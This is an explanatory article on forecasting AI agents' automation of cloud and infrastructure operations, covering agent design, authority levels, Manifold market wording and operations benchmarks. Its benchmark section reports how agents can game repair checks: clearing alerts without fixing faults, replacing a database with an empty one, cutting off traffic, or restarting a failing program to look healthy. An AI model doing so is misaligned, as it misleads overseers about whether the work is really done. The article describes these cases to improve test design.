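# Forecasting AI automation of cloud operations and IT infrastructure management

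## What infrastructure operations are and what automating them means

Infrastructure operations is the work of supplying the computers, storage and networks that software runs on, and of keeping that software available. System administrators have long done this work, but at many companies it now falls to site reliability engineers (SREs), who use software engineering to keep services running and repair them when they fail. Almost all of the work is done through text. An engineer types a command or edits a configuration file, reads the output and decides what to do next. This suits AI agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. Agents can already operate cloud accounts and small clusters through the interfaces that human operators use. How much of the work they will take over by about 2030 depends a good deal on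 how one defines the work and what counts as taking it over.

### A service on rented machines

A ten-person company that sells appointment booking to dental clinics might rent all its servers from a cloud platform. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) defines cloud computing as on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can take up and release with little or no contact with the provider's staff. The booking company buys the type called infrastructure as a service. It controls the operating systems, storage and applications, and perhaps some firewall settings. The provider is responsible for the physical servers, disks and network equipment, including replacing failed disks.

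An engineer starts by renting a machine, either through a web console or by typing a command. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, the machine is called an "instance". AWS's *Launch an Amazon EC2 instance* describes it as a virtual server that starts from a stored image containing the operating system and applications.

Setting up infrastructure by clicking leaves nothing that a colleague can rerun when the company wants an identical copy for testing, so engineers write infrastructure as code, which consists of text files describing the machines, networks and databases they want. Terraform is a common tool for this. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* describes a workflow in which the engineer writes the desired end state, Terraform produces a plan of everything it would create, update or destroy, and it applies the plan only after someone approves. The plan is worth reading because a small edit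 can have large effects. For example, changing one property of a private network can make Terraform rebuild the whole network.

The next job is to set permissions. The booking software has to read appointments but should not be able to delete the database. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends granting only the permissions that a task requires, a rule known as least privilege, and granting them through roles with temporary credentials where possible instead of long-lived keys. AWS accepts that a team may start with broad permissions while it learns what it needs, and offers a tool that drafts a narrower policy from the log of what a role did. Permissions deserve attention because they also set the outer limit on what an agent can break.

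The company packs its software into containers (bundles of a program and what it needs to run) and deploys them with Kubernetes, widely used software that runs and restarts containers across a group of machines. As Kubernetes' *Overview* describes, the engineer again declares a desired state, say four copies of version 12, and Kubernetes moves the actual state towards it at a controlled rate. If version 12 has problems, the engineer can go back to version 11.

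Once the service is running, monitoring software collects metrics (numbers such as memory use), logs, and traces that follow a single request from one component to the next, and it alerts an engineer when a metric crosses a set threshold. Operating systems also need security patches, and disks fill up. Google's engineers call the repetitive part of this work toil, which *Eliminating Toil* describes as work that tends to be manual, repetitive, automatable and without lasting value, and that grows in step with the service. A later Google chapter, also titled *Eliminating Toil*, gives the example of an engineer who logs in to a web server when its temporary directory is 95% full.

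*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on automating service operations, defines an incident as a period in which a service violates or credibly threatens an operational objective, such as a target for response time. It divides the response into six stages: engineers detect that something is wrong, triage the alerts (group them, judge their severity and find an owner), localise the fault to a component, diagnose the mechanism, repair the running system, and learn from the incident, for instance by adding a test or updating the written procedure. Many papers call the repair stage "mitigation".

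One of their examples shows why the middle stages are hard. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills, and the program stalls while it tries to free some. Payments slow down, and the checkout component retries the slow calls, which adds traffic and slows everything further until the service misses its target. The alert reports only a symptom, slow responses. Zhao and colleagues take the root cause to be the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Restarting the program improves response times for a while but leaves the fault in place, so anyone who checked five minutes later would approve the wrong repair. Rolling back the release removes the fault, but the incident lasts until response times and the backlog of queued work return to normal.

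When the company retires the service, somebody has to switch everything off. AWS charges standard fees from when an instance is launched until it is terminated, even if it sits idle, according to its *Launch a test EC2 instance and connect to it*. Forgotten roles and keys are easier to overlook because they cost nothing and so don't appear on a bill.

### When the team owns the machines

A university laboratory with a dozen servers in a back room faces most of the same tasks, plus several that a cloud provider would otherwise handle. In a chapter on its history of automation, Google lists the steps for bringing up one of its clusters: fit out the building for power and cooling, install the core network switches, install a few racks of servers, configure basic services and then storage and computing, add the remaining racks, and assign resources to the teams that will use them. The laboratory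 does a smaller version of this work. An agent that works through a command line can do the configuring and identify a failed disk, but a person has to remove the disk.

Much of the software work is keeping the machines alike. The first steps in SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* are to synchronise clocks, users and groups across the cluster and to put the same authentication key on every node (machine). The administrator then installs Slurm, the job scheduler that SchedMD develops. According to SchedMD's *Overview*, Slurm allocates nodes to users for a period of time, starts and monitors their jobs, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. Administrators group nodes into partitions, which act as separate queues with their own limits on job length, job size and permitted users. Researchers usually reach the cluster through a login node, which Virginia Tech ARC's *Slurm Overview and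 Quick Reference* defines as the publicly accessible entry point.

The owner also has to provide shared storage. This is true even for a team that runs Kubernetes on its own hardware, since Kubernetes includes neither a cluster storage system nor a system for maintaining the machines themselves. The laboratory also has less room for error than a cloud customer, who can replace a misconfigured server in minutes. It has to keep using the same twelve machines, and an agent that reboots one of them could interrupt a colleague's three-day calculation.

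### How an agent differs from a script

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, manages its context and runs its commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's coding agent, which applies unchanged to operations. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a command. If it requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to everything sent so far, and queries the model again.

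Suppose such an agent is assigned the web server with the full disk. The model issues a command to report disk usage, and the output shows a temporary directory at 95%. It then lists the largest files there, finds old logs, checks whether any program still has them open, deletes the ones not in use, and checks the disk again. Nobody wrote that sequence beforehand. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another command. A long investigation may take hundreds of commands, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to condense the earlier history. The quality of the harness therefore affects the result, and operations benchmarks always score a model together with a specific harness.

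Chen, Shetty and colleagues, in *AIOpsLab*, a test environment for operations agents, reduce the interface to a single function: the current state of the service goes in as text, and the next action comes out as text. Zhao and colleagues give the same step as a formula. With words in place of most of their symbols, it runs

$$\text{decision} \sim \pi(\text{causes},\ \text{observations},\ \text{dependencies},\ \text{knowledge},\ \text{tools},\ \text{permissions}).$$

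Here $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses, and $\sim$ means that the choice is partly random, so the same inputs can lead to different decisions. The decision may be a query, a test, a change to the system, a call for human help, or a stop. It depends on the causes the agent currently suspects, everything it has observed, the map of which components depend on which, operational knowledge such as past incidents, the tools at hand, and the agent's permissions. If the decision is a change, it must be in the set of changes that need no new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of a cause, but it cannot enlarge that set.

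Automation in this field is far older than language models. Google describes a typical path using the example of failover, the switch to a standby database when the main one fails. At first an engineer does it by hand. Then the engineer keeps a script for it in a home directory, the script grows into a general tool that everyone uses, the database ships with its own failover script, and finally the database switches over without outside help. Kubernetes automates other tasks. Its autoscaling can add copies of a program when processor use rises, and its self-healing restarts failed containers and replaces lost ones. Engineers must still deal with the underlying application fault separately, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so in the payment example self-healing would keep restarting the leaking program without fixing the leak.

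Runbooks are written procedures for known problems. A person following one can notice when a step makes no sense, while a script follows only the path its author foresaw. An agent can read the runbook, see that the situation differs, and look elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues treat this ability to choose the next observation based on the last one as the dividing line between agents and scripts. It also makes agents harder to predict. An engineer can read a script before it runs and expect it to behave much the same each time, but nobody can read an agent's path in advance.

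In *AI in SRE*, Google's account of its own agents, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue that production systems have become too complex for traditional automation to handle fully. They build such agents, so this view is to be expected. But their design still uses plenty of traditional automation. To divert traffic away from a group of machines, for example, an agent must send a request to a control system with fixed rules instead of running a script. That system checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere and enforces rate limits, whoever sends the request.

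### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

An agent's authority to act is separate from its ability. Zhao and colleagues and Google's engineers both grade authority from L0 to L4, but their levels do not match, so an "L3" with no scale named in a product announcement or paper could mean either of two quite different levels of authority.

| Authority | Who does what | Zhao and colleagues | Papapanagiotou and colleagues |
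|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The agent investigates and recommends; a person makes every change | L1, L2 | L1 |
| Acts after approval | The agent prepares a change and makes it once a person agrees | L3 | L2 |
| Acts alone | The agent makes changes within set limits without asking | L4 | L3, L4 |

Google's top level goes beyond the survey's scale. At that level, the system devises a sequence of actions for an unfamiliar incident, monitors their effects and tries alternatives until the service is stable. The survey's L4 allows only reversible actions that people have approved in advance.

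Permissions and tools enforce these levels. An agent with read-only access can only advise, however capable its model is. Terraform's pause between plan and apply can serve as an approval step for an agent that writes configuration. Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that an agent should have its own identity, with access granted on demand, and should never use the standing credentials of the engineer who built it.

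Zhao and colleagues sorted 22 published systems by the authority each one exercised when its developers evaluated it. Fourteen gave advice based on material supplied to them, six ran their own read-only queries, and two changed running systems without asking for approval. None waited for human approval and then made a change, which is a little odd because Google starts its agents at that level. The count covers research literature, much of it from 2024 and 2025, and is a poor guide to the products companies now use.

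### Ability, reliability, adoption and job loss

"AI can do this job" may mean that an agent has done the task at least once, that it does the task nearly every time without supervision, that organisations allow it to do the task, or that they employ fewer people as a result. Each of these can be true without the next one being true.

An incident with Google's older automation shows that a system can be able to do a task without doing it reliably. Engineers had set up a multi-petabyte storage cluster to leave the first disk of each machine unused, for speed. A year later, an automated process that could prepare machines from scratch treated the unused first disks as a sign that the machines held no data, and it erased the entire cluster at once. The data survived because there were copies elsewhere. Rarer failures matter too, because operations consist of many tasks in a row. An agent that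 gets 90% of tasks right, with independent failures, completes twenty without a mistake only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). At 99%, the figure is about 82%.

Reliability without adoption is harder to document because a system that nobody trusts rarely gets the chance to build a track record. Google's rules allow for it, though. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the approval stage as partly temporary, with people signing off on each change until they trust the safety checks. During that period, an agent could be right every time and still need approval for every change.

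The team that ran Google's advertising database automated most of its routine operations without job losses. A manual failover took 30 to 90 minutes. In 2009 the team finished a program that did it in under 30 seconds 95% of the time, and after the wider move to automatic management, the hours the team spent on routine operations fell by 95%. The engineers used the time to improve other parts of the infrastructure. This was one team at a company with plenty of other work, and an employer with less to do might have cut jobs. In Google's surveys, which predate language-model agents, SREs reported spending about a third of their time on toil on average, with individual answers ranging from none to 80%. The other two thirds, which once looked safe from automation, include writing and modifying software, which agents now also do.

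### What a forecast has to fix

The claim "AI will run cloud infrastructure by 2030" could be judged true or false on the same facts. Anyone who writes a prediction market question about it, for example on Manifold, has to specify the tasks, the agent's access, the human help it may receive, the threshold for success, and the deadline.

AIOpsLab is a useful model for some of these. Chen and colleagues define a test problem as $P = (T, C, S)$, where $T$ is a task, $C$ is a context and $S$ is the expected solution. The context is $C = (E, I)$. The environment $E$, which includes the fault the testers planted, is hidden from the agent. The information $I$ covers the problem description, the available commands, and the logs and metrics the agent can look up. For repairs, where several solutions may work, they check the state of the whole system afterwards, in case the agent fixed one component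 and damaged another. This specifies the task, the agent's access, and what counts as success on a single attempt. A forecaster must still decide how many attempts must succeed, by what date, and whether a person may step in.

A forecast for the booking company might be that, by 31 December 2030, an agent with administrator rights on an empty cloud account will build the service to a written specification and keep it within its response-time target for 30 days, in at least 95 of 100 trials, with no human help after the first instruction. Letting a person approve each change makes the claim much weaker, because the approver will catch some of the mistakes. If one success in 100 trials is enough, the forecast is only about whether an agent can do the job at all, not how reliably. If the forecast instead counts the companies that run their services this way, the same agents could make the original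 version true and the new one false.

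## How prediction markets define and price the question

Manifold is a website where anyone can post a question about the future and users bet on the answer with a play currency called mana. In February 2026, its traders put the chance that an AI will be able to help manage cloud infrastructure by 2030 at 78%. Only about ten people had traded, and the question doesn't specify how often the AI must succeed or whether a person may check its work.

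### How bets become a probability

A YES share pays one mana if the question resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, so a trader who thinks YES is 90% likely gains on average by buying at 0.78. Buying raises the price. The seller is often a program that holds a pool of $y$ YES shares and $n$ NO shares. In the simplest version that Manifold's *Maniswap* describes, the program keeps the product $yn$ constant and quotes the probability

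$$P = \frac{n}{y+n}.$$

Suppose the pool has 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares, which puts the price of YES at 40%. A trader spends one mana on YES. The program turns the mana into one share of each kind and adds them to the pool, which then holds 4 YES and 3 NO. It gives the trader 2 YES shares, because that returns the product of the two share counts to 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO shares, and the price is 60%. Anyone who thinks 60% is too high can buy NO to lower the price.

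The person who posted the question decides how it resolves. Manifold lets creators use their own judgment, and its moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances.

### What the cloud question asks

Vincent Luczkow, an engineer who does not work in devops (the combined work of writing software and running it), created Manifold's *AI "devops" #2*. Under the market's description, the AI must be able to do the technical tasks that an entry-level devops engineer might handle. This is a stricter standard than the one in the title, which is that an AI can "help manage" cloud infrastructure. Any chatbot that drafts a Terraform file arguably does that already.

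The agent gets some permissions on a cloud account, along with Slack, email and perhaps video chat so it can ask colleagues what they want. It works through the web console and command line that human customers use, with no special access. Otherwise, a cloud provider could meet the criteria by building a private connection that suits its own agent. This rule also makes the job harder. Researchers at Project Vera built four prototype agents for four standard ways of managing a cloud. They found the agents promising but concluded that today's cloud interfaces were not designed for agents.

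Luczkow gives examples instead of a full list of tasks:

- create, read, change and delete machines and storage
- build a machine image to a specification, such as particular versions of Python and PyTorch plus the company's code, and start machines from it
- run simple queries on stored data
- assign users sensible roles, which rules out making everyone an administrator
- set up a cloud service that the organisation has not used before

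The AI has to do all this in response to requests from users and managers. Planning the organisation's overall cloud policy is deliberately left to people.

Every example involves setting something up or answering a routine request, and none involves an incident. An agent that could build the clinic-booking service from scratch, but couldn't diagnose why it was running out of memory a month later, could still do everything on the list. However, many companies expect junior engineers to help when a service fails, so the phrase "entry-level devops engineer" could be read to include incidents. Luczkow invited readers to post missing tasks in the comments, but the only comment on the February page is an advertisement.

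The deadline is also ambiguous. "By 2030" normally means before 1 January 2030, but some traders may read it as by the end of 2030.

### Onboarding, training runs and clusters

Luczkow's companion question on Manifold, *AI "devops" #1*, is whether an AI will be able to join a software team by 2028. The AI gets full control of a workstation and access to the team's chat. Within five business days it must set up a machine that can download, build and edit one of the organisation's main codebases, and it must get one pull request (a proposed change to the code) accepted, even if the change is trivial. The same AI must do this in at least three different environments, for example Python on a local machine, TypeScript on AWS and C++ on Azure.

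This is a much smaller job than a junior engineer's, yet the price in December 2025 was only 63%, with eight traders. One reason may be that the question resolves NO if nobody tries, which Luczkow considered reasonably likely. A company with a capable agent has little reason to put it through a five-day induction designed for people. The deadline is also about two years earlier than the cloud question's, so the gap between 63% and 78% can't be attributed to the difficulty of the work. One trader asked whether the ability was enough for a YES or whether a company had to make an honest attempt, and had received no answer by December.

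A third question, Manifold's *Any frontier AI company states AI fully managed >$1M training run*, is about an agent's authority over a training run, the long, expensive computation that produces an AI model. It resolves YES only if, by the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind publishes an official statement that an agent started and managed such a run. The agent must choose at least one important setting itself and be able to change settings or reallocate computers without a person reviewing the change first. A person may give one overall go-ahead at the start, but the run doesn't count if the agent needs approval to resume after a pause or failure.

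An automated system generated this question. The threshold is $1 million in the title but $10 million in the detailed criteria, so a trader who read only the title would have expected a much easier event to count. The price was 31% in May 2026, after two traders had exchanged 21 mana. Even with heavy trading, the price would reflect both whether a lab delegated a $10 million run and whether it disclosed doing so, because the question would stay at NO if the lab kept quiet.

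Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists Luczkow's most-traded markets, and none is about running a small computing cluster. The closest is Manifold's *AI for AI 2*, on when an AI will do the technical work of a senior machine-learning engineer. Its examples include setting up Kubernetes with Volcano, a scheduler for batch jobs, and deciding how to divide a model's training across a given cluster. Someone must have deployed the AI, and one that could only talk a person through the steps doesn't count. In April 2026, after four people had traded, the price was 50% for the start of 2027 and 72% for the start of 2028. The AI must also implement research papers and suggest improvements to algorithms, so an agent could run a university cluster well for years before this question resolved YES.

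### Three hard cases

The table gives the most natural reading of each question when an agent gets 95% of its tasks right, makes one dangerous permission error, or works only while a person approves each step.

| Case | Cloud question | Onboarding question | Training-run question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% success | Unclear; there is no pass threshold | YES, after one accepted change in each of three environments | YES, after one qualifying run |
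| One dangerous permission error | Unclear; the text forbids only making everyone an administrator | Probably YES; no rule covers it | YES, if the company still publishes the statement |
| A person approves each step | Unclear; the text doesn't mention approval | Probably YES; the AI may ask for help and permissions | NO |

The cloud question is the vaguest of the three on the points that matter most to an employer. An agent with a 95% success rate that handled twenty requests a day would get about one wrong daily. That might be tolerable if the error were a missing software package that a colleague noticed and requested again. It would be much worse if the agent gave the booking software permission to delete the appointment database and nobody noticed until the data was gone. Luczkow asks only for access control that is roughly sane, and AWS accepts that teams may start with broad permissions,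 so a role with too many permissions might pass.

Cases where a human must approve the AI's actions are even harder to judge. The AI has "some" permissions and a chat account, and a careful company might well have it post each command for a colleague to approve before running it. If the colleague approves every command, the agent has shown that it can do the work, but not that it can do so unsupervised. If the colleague rejects one command in ten, the evidence that it can do the work is weaker.

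### What 78% can hide

Traders are betting on Luczkow's ruling, which may differ from the facts about what agents can do. The price combines both:

$$P(\text{YES}) = P(\text{able})\,P(\text{ruled YES} \mid \text{able}) + P(\text{not able})\,P(\text{ruled YES} \mid \text{not able}).$$

If Luczkow would never rule YES on an agent that falls short, the last term is zero. Traders who are 95% sure that agents will be able in time, and who think an able agent has an 82% chance of getting a YES, should then pay $0.95 \times 0.82 \approx 0.78$. Traders who are 82% sure about ability and 95% sure about the ruling would pay the same. A lenient judge can push the price above the probability that agents are able. If that probability is 70%, and the chance of a YES is 95% for able agents and 38% for agents that fall short, the price is again about 0.78.

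An earlier Manifold question gives some idea of how Luczkow will rule. *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* required an AI that could take ordinary descriptions of coding tasks and do a new graduate's full work cycle, including writing tests and discussing requirements with managers. Traders put the probability at 72% in April 2025 and 25% by mid-December, and Luczkow resolved the question NO on 6 January 2026. Luczkow explained that it felt incredibly close, but that giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a junior developer's workload and only reviewing the results wasn't yet useful.

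One trader objected that the written criteria had never included that test. The trader reported that three AI systems, when asked the question, all favoured YES, and argued that "just out of undergrad" is not an especially strict standard. Luczkow replied that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification and that the low price showed they agreed with the ruling. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because by the end traders were trying to guess what Luczkow would decide, and a correct guess is little evidence that the decision was right. An automated summary of Luczkow's comments had made things worse by adding that models available at the time of resolution could not count as replacing entry-level coders, which, taken literally, made YES impossible.

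The cloud question has the same "entry-level" standard and the same judge. An agent could do each of the example tasks and the question could still resolve NO if Luczkow again asks whether handing over a whole junior workload is worth the trouble. But agents have until 2030 to meet the standard, and Luczkow thought they had nearly met it in coding by January 2026.

Another of Luczkow's markets, *AI for AI 1* on Manifold, is about when a model could replace an intern in machine-learning engineering. In May 2026, the option for 1 January 2026 was still open, at 75%. What models could do on that date was already settled, so the remaining doubt was mostly about how Luczkow would judge it.

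### Ten traders and a distant deadline

A small bet can move the price of the cloud question a long way. The market had about 1,000 mana of liquidity (the capital available to trade against) and 1,900 mana of total trading. If the pool began with 1,000 shares of each kind, the simple formula implies that a bet of about 470 mana on NO would take the price from 78% to 50%, provided that no standing orders from other traders absorbed part of it. A new account gets 1,000 mana free, which is enough to place that bet. Manifold's *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade* explains that past trading does little to prevent such swings, because earlier buyers' shares are already paired off and a new bet needs someone to take the other side now.

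Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used 817 Manifold markets to test whether other traders correct such a move. In each market, they randomly chose to bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five, or place no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60. Prices moved back fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly, and the effect of the bets was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on another site were harder to move.

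Large distortions can disappear much faster. In *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls that the blogger Scott Alexander spent 200 mana to push a Manifold market from 4% to 95%, and traders returned it to 4% within 40 minutes. That market was busier, and 95% was obviously wrong, whereas a price of 73% or 83% on the cloud question would surprise nobody. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their five-point shifts may have lasted because the resulting prices looked plausible.

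The long deadline gives informed traders less reason to correct a mistake. Someone who is 95% sure of YES and buys at 0.78 expects to gain about 22%, but has to wait nearly four years for it, which comes to roughly 5% a year. A question that resolves next month may offer more. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, studied this problem on Polymarket, a real-money site, and model the price as

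$$\text{price} = \text{expected payout} \times D(\tau), \qquad D(\tau) \le 1,$$

where $D$ shrinks as the time $\tau$ until payment grows. Their example is a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months NO traded at around $0.96, and few people would take that as a 4% chance of the Second Coming. A buyer at that price earned about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year. Adjusting for the delay removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency of near-certain bets to look underpriced when payment was far off.

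The size of this effect on Manifold is hard to estimate because mana can't earn interest in a savings account, though traders can still use it on other questions. Manifold reduces the problem by offering loans against existing bets, but only in markets with more than ten traders, so the cloud question probably just missed qualifying. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that long-running markets without interest have less trading and worse prices. It also warns against scaling the error with time, because extending an earlier model to two years gives implausibly large errors of more than 30 percentage points.

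There is still a decent case for using such prices. Manifold's markets are well calibrated overall, according to Rasooly and Rozzi, so events priced at 80% happen about 80% of the time. The LessWrong commenter who recalled Alexander's test also reports that, in Manifold's own statistics, accuracy peaks at around 10 to 20 traders. Automated market makers also seem to work well with few traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to different market designs over 147 questions. Markets in which people traded with a program were more accurate than markets in which they traded only with each other, especially when there were few traders. The program used a different formula from Manifold's, but it also always offered a price.

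A prediction site can be well calibrated overall and still be biased on one type of question. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and argues that a distortion can survive when few informed traders bet against it. Calibration also compares prices only with the creators' rulings on resolved questions, so it can't show whether traders on a question open until 2030 are right about AI.

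The 78% is best read as the opinion of a few interested people in early 2026 that YES was more likely than not. It is weak evidence against the view that agents have almost no chance. It is too rough to show whether 70% or 85% is the better estimate, and by December 2026 it was ten months old.

### A stricter version of the question

A question can include exact numbers and still be imprecise. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, copied from a Metaculus question, requires a robot to prepare at least twenty dishes in at least three unfamiliar kitchens, with a failure rate of no more than 1%. Twenty dishes are too few to check that rate, because a robot that spoils 5% of its dishes still has a 36% chance of cooking twenty without a failure.

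The following version of the cloud question keeps Luczkow's tasks and gives definite answers to the three hard cases.

> Before 1 January 2030, will an AI agent complete at least 190 of 200 entry-level cloud tasks in a public test, with no human approval of its steps and no dangerous permission error? Any company must be able to buy or download the agent, and its model and harness must stay the same throughout the test. The agent uses the web console, command line and workplace chat that a human employee would use. The test has 40 trials of each of five tasks: managing machines and storage; building a machine image and starting machines from it; answering questions by querying stored data; assigning roles to staff and software; and setting up a service that is new to the account. In each trial, the agent gets one attempt and four hours to meet a written specification that its developer has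 not seen. An independent tester counts the trial as a success only if the account meets every line of the specification at the end. The agent starts with the permissions the task needs and cannot widen them itself. It may ask for more in chat, and the tester grants only what a written policy allows. A dangerous permission error is any grant that exposes private data to outsiders, or that gives a person or program administrator or deletion rights the specification withholds. One such error fails the whole test, even if the agent later reverses it. People may answer questions about what the company wants, but they may not approve, correct or repeat any of the agent's steps. The tester announces the test in advance, and only the first announced test of each agent counts. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, three judges named at the start each estimate the chance that the best available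 agent would have passed, and the question resolves to the middle estimate.

If the trials are independent, an agent with a true success rate of 95% has about a 58% chance of reaching 190 successes in 200 trials. That chance is about 96% for an agent with a true rate of 97%, and less than 1% for one with a true rate of 90%. The permission rule is stricter. An agent that makes a dangerous error once in every 100 trials has only a 13% chance of finishing all 200 without one, compared with 82% for an agent that makes one in every 1,000. An agent also fails if it needs approval for each step.

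The last rule addresses the weakness of the onboarding question, which counts a lack of interest the same as a lack of ability. The rule is adapted from *Long list of AI questions*, which words many of its forecasting questions so that a "resolution council" can rule on them. It works on Manifold because creators there can resolve a question to a percentage. Resolution still requires some judgment, because even formal criteria produce odd cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties", a phrase that might cover being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Two testers could similarly disagree about whether a shared folder exposes private data.

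The new version would not necessarily trade below 78%. The agent has to do more, but there is much less doubt about how one person will resolve the question. The new version still excludes incidents and small clusters, which need different tests, and it does not measure adoption. Adoption would need a separate question, which could reuse the training-run market's approval rules almost unchanged.

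## How operations tests are built and graded

A forecasting question that relies on a public test needs that test to be graded correctly. Researchers have built many tests of agents in operations, but most cover incidents rather than the routine setup work in Manifold's cloud question. The scores are easy to misread because a repair that passes one test might fail another, and the same three attempts can score 67% or 100%, depending on the formula.

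### From a healthy system to a verdict

To build the 20 incident tests in *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) first install a complete application on a Kubernetes cluster. Two of their three applications are open-source business programs, and the third is a workplace chat system that they wrote themselves, with 45 services. They freeze each application at one version so that later updates can't change the test. They also run programs that imitate users.

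Before any agent attempts a task, testers record the healthy application's response times under heavy and light load, its error rate, the length of its queues, and whether it returns the data that users save. They use these measurements to set the limits that the system must meet after a repair. Measuring first keeps them from adjusting the limits to suit the results.

The testers then inject a fault, which means they deliberately break the system in a known way. They may change a setting such as a timeout before starting the application, make a small change to its code, or arrange for a problem to develop while it runs. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) starts the agent only after its software confirms that the fault has set off the expected alert.

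The agent then receives a short instruction and limited access. In Incident-Arena, it works from a single container, where it can read metrics and logs but not alter them. It can make only the changes the task permits. Some tasks offer a few specific repair commands, while others let the agent edit source code and rebuild the program. The agent cannot access the verifier, the program that grades the result.

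Once the system is ready, the agent has up to 60 minutes to repair it and can end the attempt earlier by declaring that it has finished. The testers then shut the agent down and watch the system for another 180 seconds while the simulated users keep using it. Without the shutdown, an agent could keep a failing program running by restarting it every few seconds. An attempt passes only if service has recovered and the repair is safe and lasting.

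### Live systems and recordings

AIOpsLab, ITBench and Incident-Arena are live tests, in which the agent works on a running system. Other tests use recorded data. In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, for example, an agent searches saved alerts, events and traces from a Kubernetes incident and names the components responsible.

A recording doesn't react to the agent's actions, so it can test diagnosis but not repair. In the payment example, an agent could correctly blame the new release, but the test wouldn't show whether it would have rolled the release back or just restarted the program. The agent is also limited to the evidence that was saved.

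Live tests cost more to run than replayed ones. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts. Each attempt used a new cluster on a rented machine with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and could last up to an hour. A replayed test needs little more than the stored files and the model. AIOpsLab can export data from its live runs for offline use, so the two kinds of test can share material.

Recordings are also more repeatable. Jha and colleagues chose model settings that minimise randomness, but OpenAI's GPT-4o still diagnosed one live incident in six of ten runs and another in only one of ten. They attribute the variation to small changes in the measurements. Processor use might be 58% in one run and 71% in the next, which changes the text that the model reads and can change how it investigates. A recording removes this variation, but the variation helps show how reliable an agent is,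 because real incidents don't repeat exactly either.

Zhao and colleagues grade evidence from E0, an untested design, to E4, a controlled comparison in production and the only grade that can establish that an agent improves outcomes. They put tests with injected faults at E1. These tests can show that one system is more accurate than another, but not how either would cope with failures that arise naturally. Replays of real production incidents rank one grade higher because they contain a realistic mix of problems, although the people who prepare them already know how each incident ended.

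### How a broken system can pass

According to Fu and colleagues' summary, AIOpsLab counts a repair as successful if every service is up afterwards. The original ITBench requires the alert to clear. A program can check either condition quickly, but a system can meet both and still be broken.

Suppose the clinic-booking company's database keeps crashing because a file is damaged, and an agent replaces the database with an empty one. The appointments are gone, but AIOpsLab's check of the whole system could miss the loss because every service is running.

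In one ITBench run, a fault corrupted web requests between services in a demonstration shop, which triggered an alert for high error rates in the checkout and email services. An agent using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B blamed a memory limit and increased the number of copies of the email service from one to two. The alert cleared, so the run counted as a successful repair even though the requests were still being corrupted.

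Jha and colleagues point out that human engineers also end incidents without finding the cause, and during an outage an extra copy of a service may be a sensible stopgap. But a stopgap and a lasting repair get the same score. An agent could also clear an error-rate alert by cutting customers off, because a service that receives no requests produces no errors. Fu and colleagues include disabling traffic among the shortcuts their verifier has to reject.

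The final state also shows little about how the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate cloud agents, warns that an agent can appear to perform well while violating policies or skipping checks. An agent that deletes a server without checking for a backup may pass the test but lose a customer's data the next time.

### The first results

In an early AIOpsLab draft, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could detect seven injected faults. OpenAI's GPT-4 detected six when it alternated written reasoning with actions, and four when it had only a command line. The older GPT-3.5 detected none with the same command line. A statistical method with no language model detected two, but took only about a second per problem.

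In later results on Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab, GPT-4 with a command line succeeded on 27% of repair tasks, the reasoning agent on 36%, and a specialised agent called OpsAgent on 67%. All three entries list GPT-4 as their model, so most of the difference probably comes from the harness.

ITBench's first results, from February 2025, were lower. Jha and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of 42 SRE scenarios. GPT-4o did best, diagnosing the incident correctly in 13.8% of runs and repairing it in 11.4%. No model repaired any scenario rated hard. The 42 scenarios were 21 incidents, each presented once with traces and once without. GPT-4o's repairs succeeded 20% of the time with traces and 3% without. Jha and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of real applications have tracing switched on.

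In the February abstract, Jha and colleagues describe 13.8% of the SRE scenarios as resolved, but that is the diagnosis rate. In the July 2025 conference version they give 11.4%, which matches the earlier repair rate. The models in both benchmarks' first results are now several generations old, so these scores are a useful baseline for measuring progress but don't show how well current agents perform.

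### Fixed checks and language-model judges

A program can check a repair by inspecting the system afterward, but a diagnosis is usually a piece of text. One AIOpsLab problem misconfigures a network port in a social-media application, and the agent has to name the affected service. The verifier accepts only the exact answer "user-service". Exact matching costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it can reject a correct answer in the wrong form. Chen and colleagues report that one agent failed some detection tasks because it couldn't answer in the required format.

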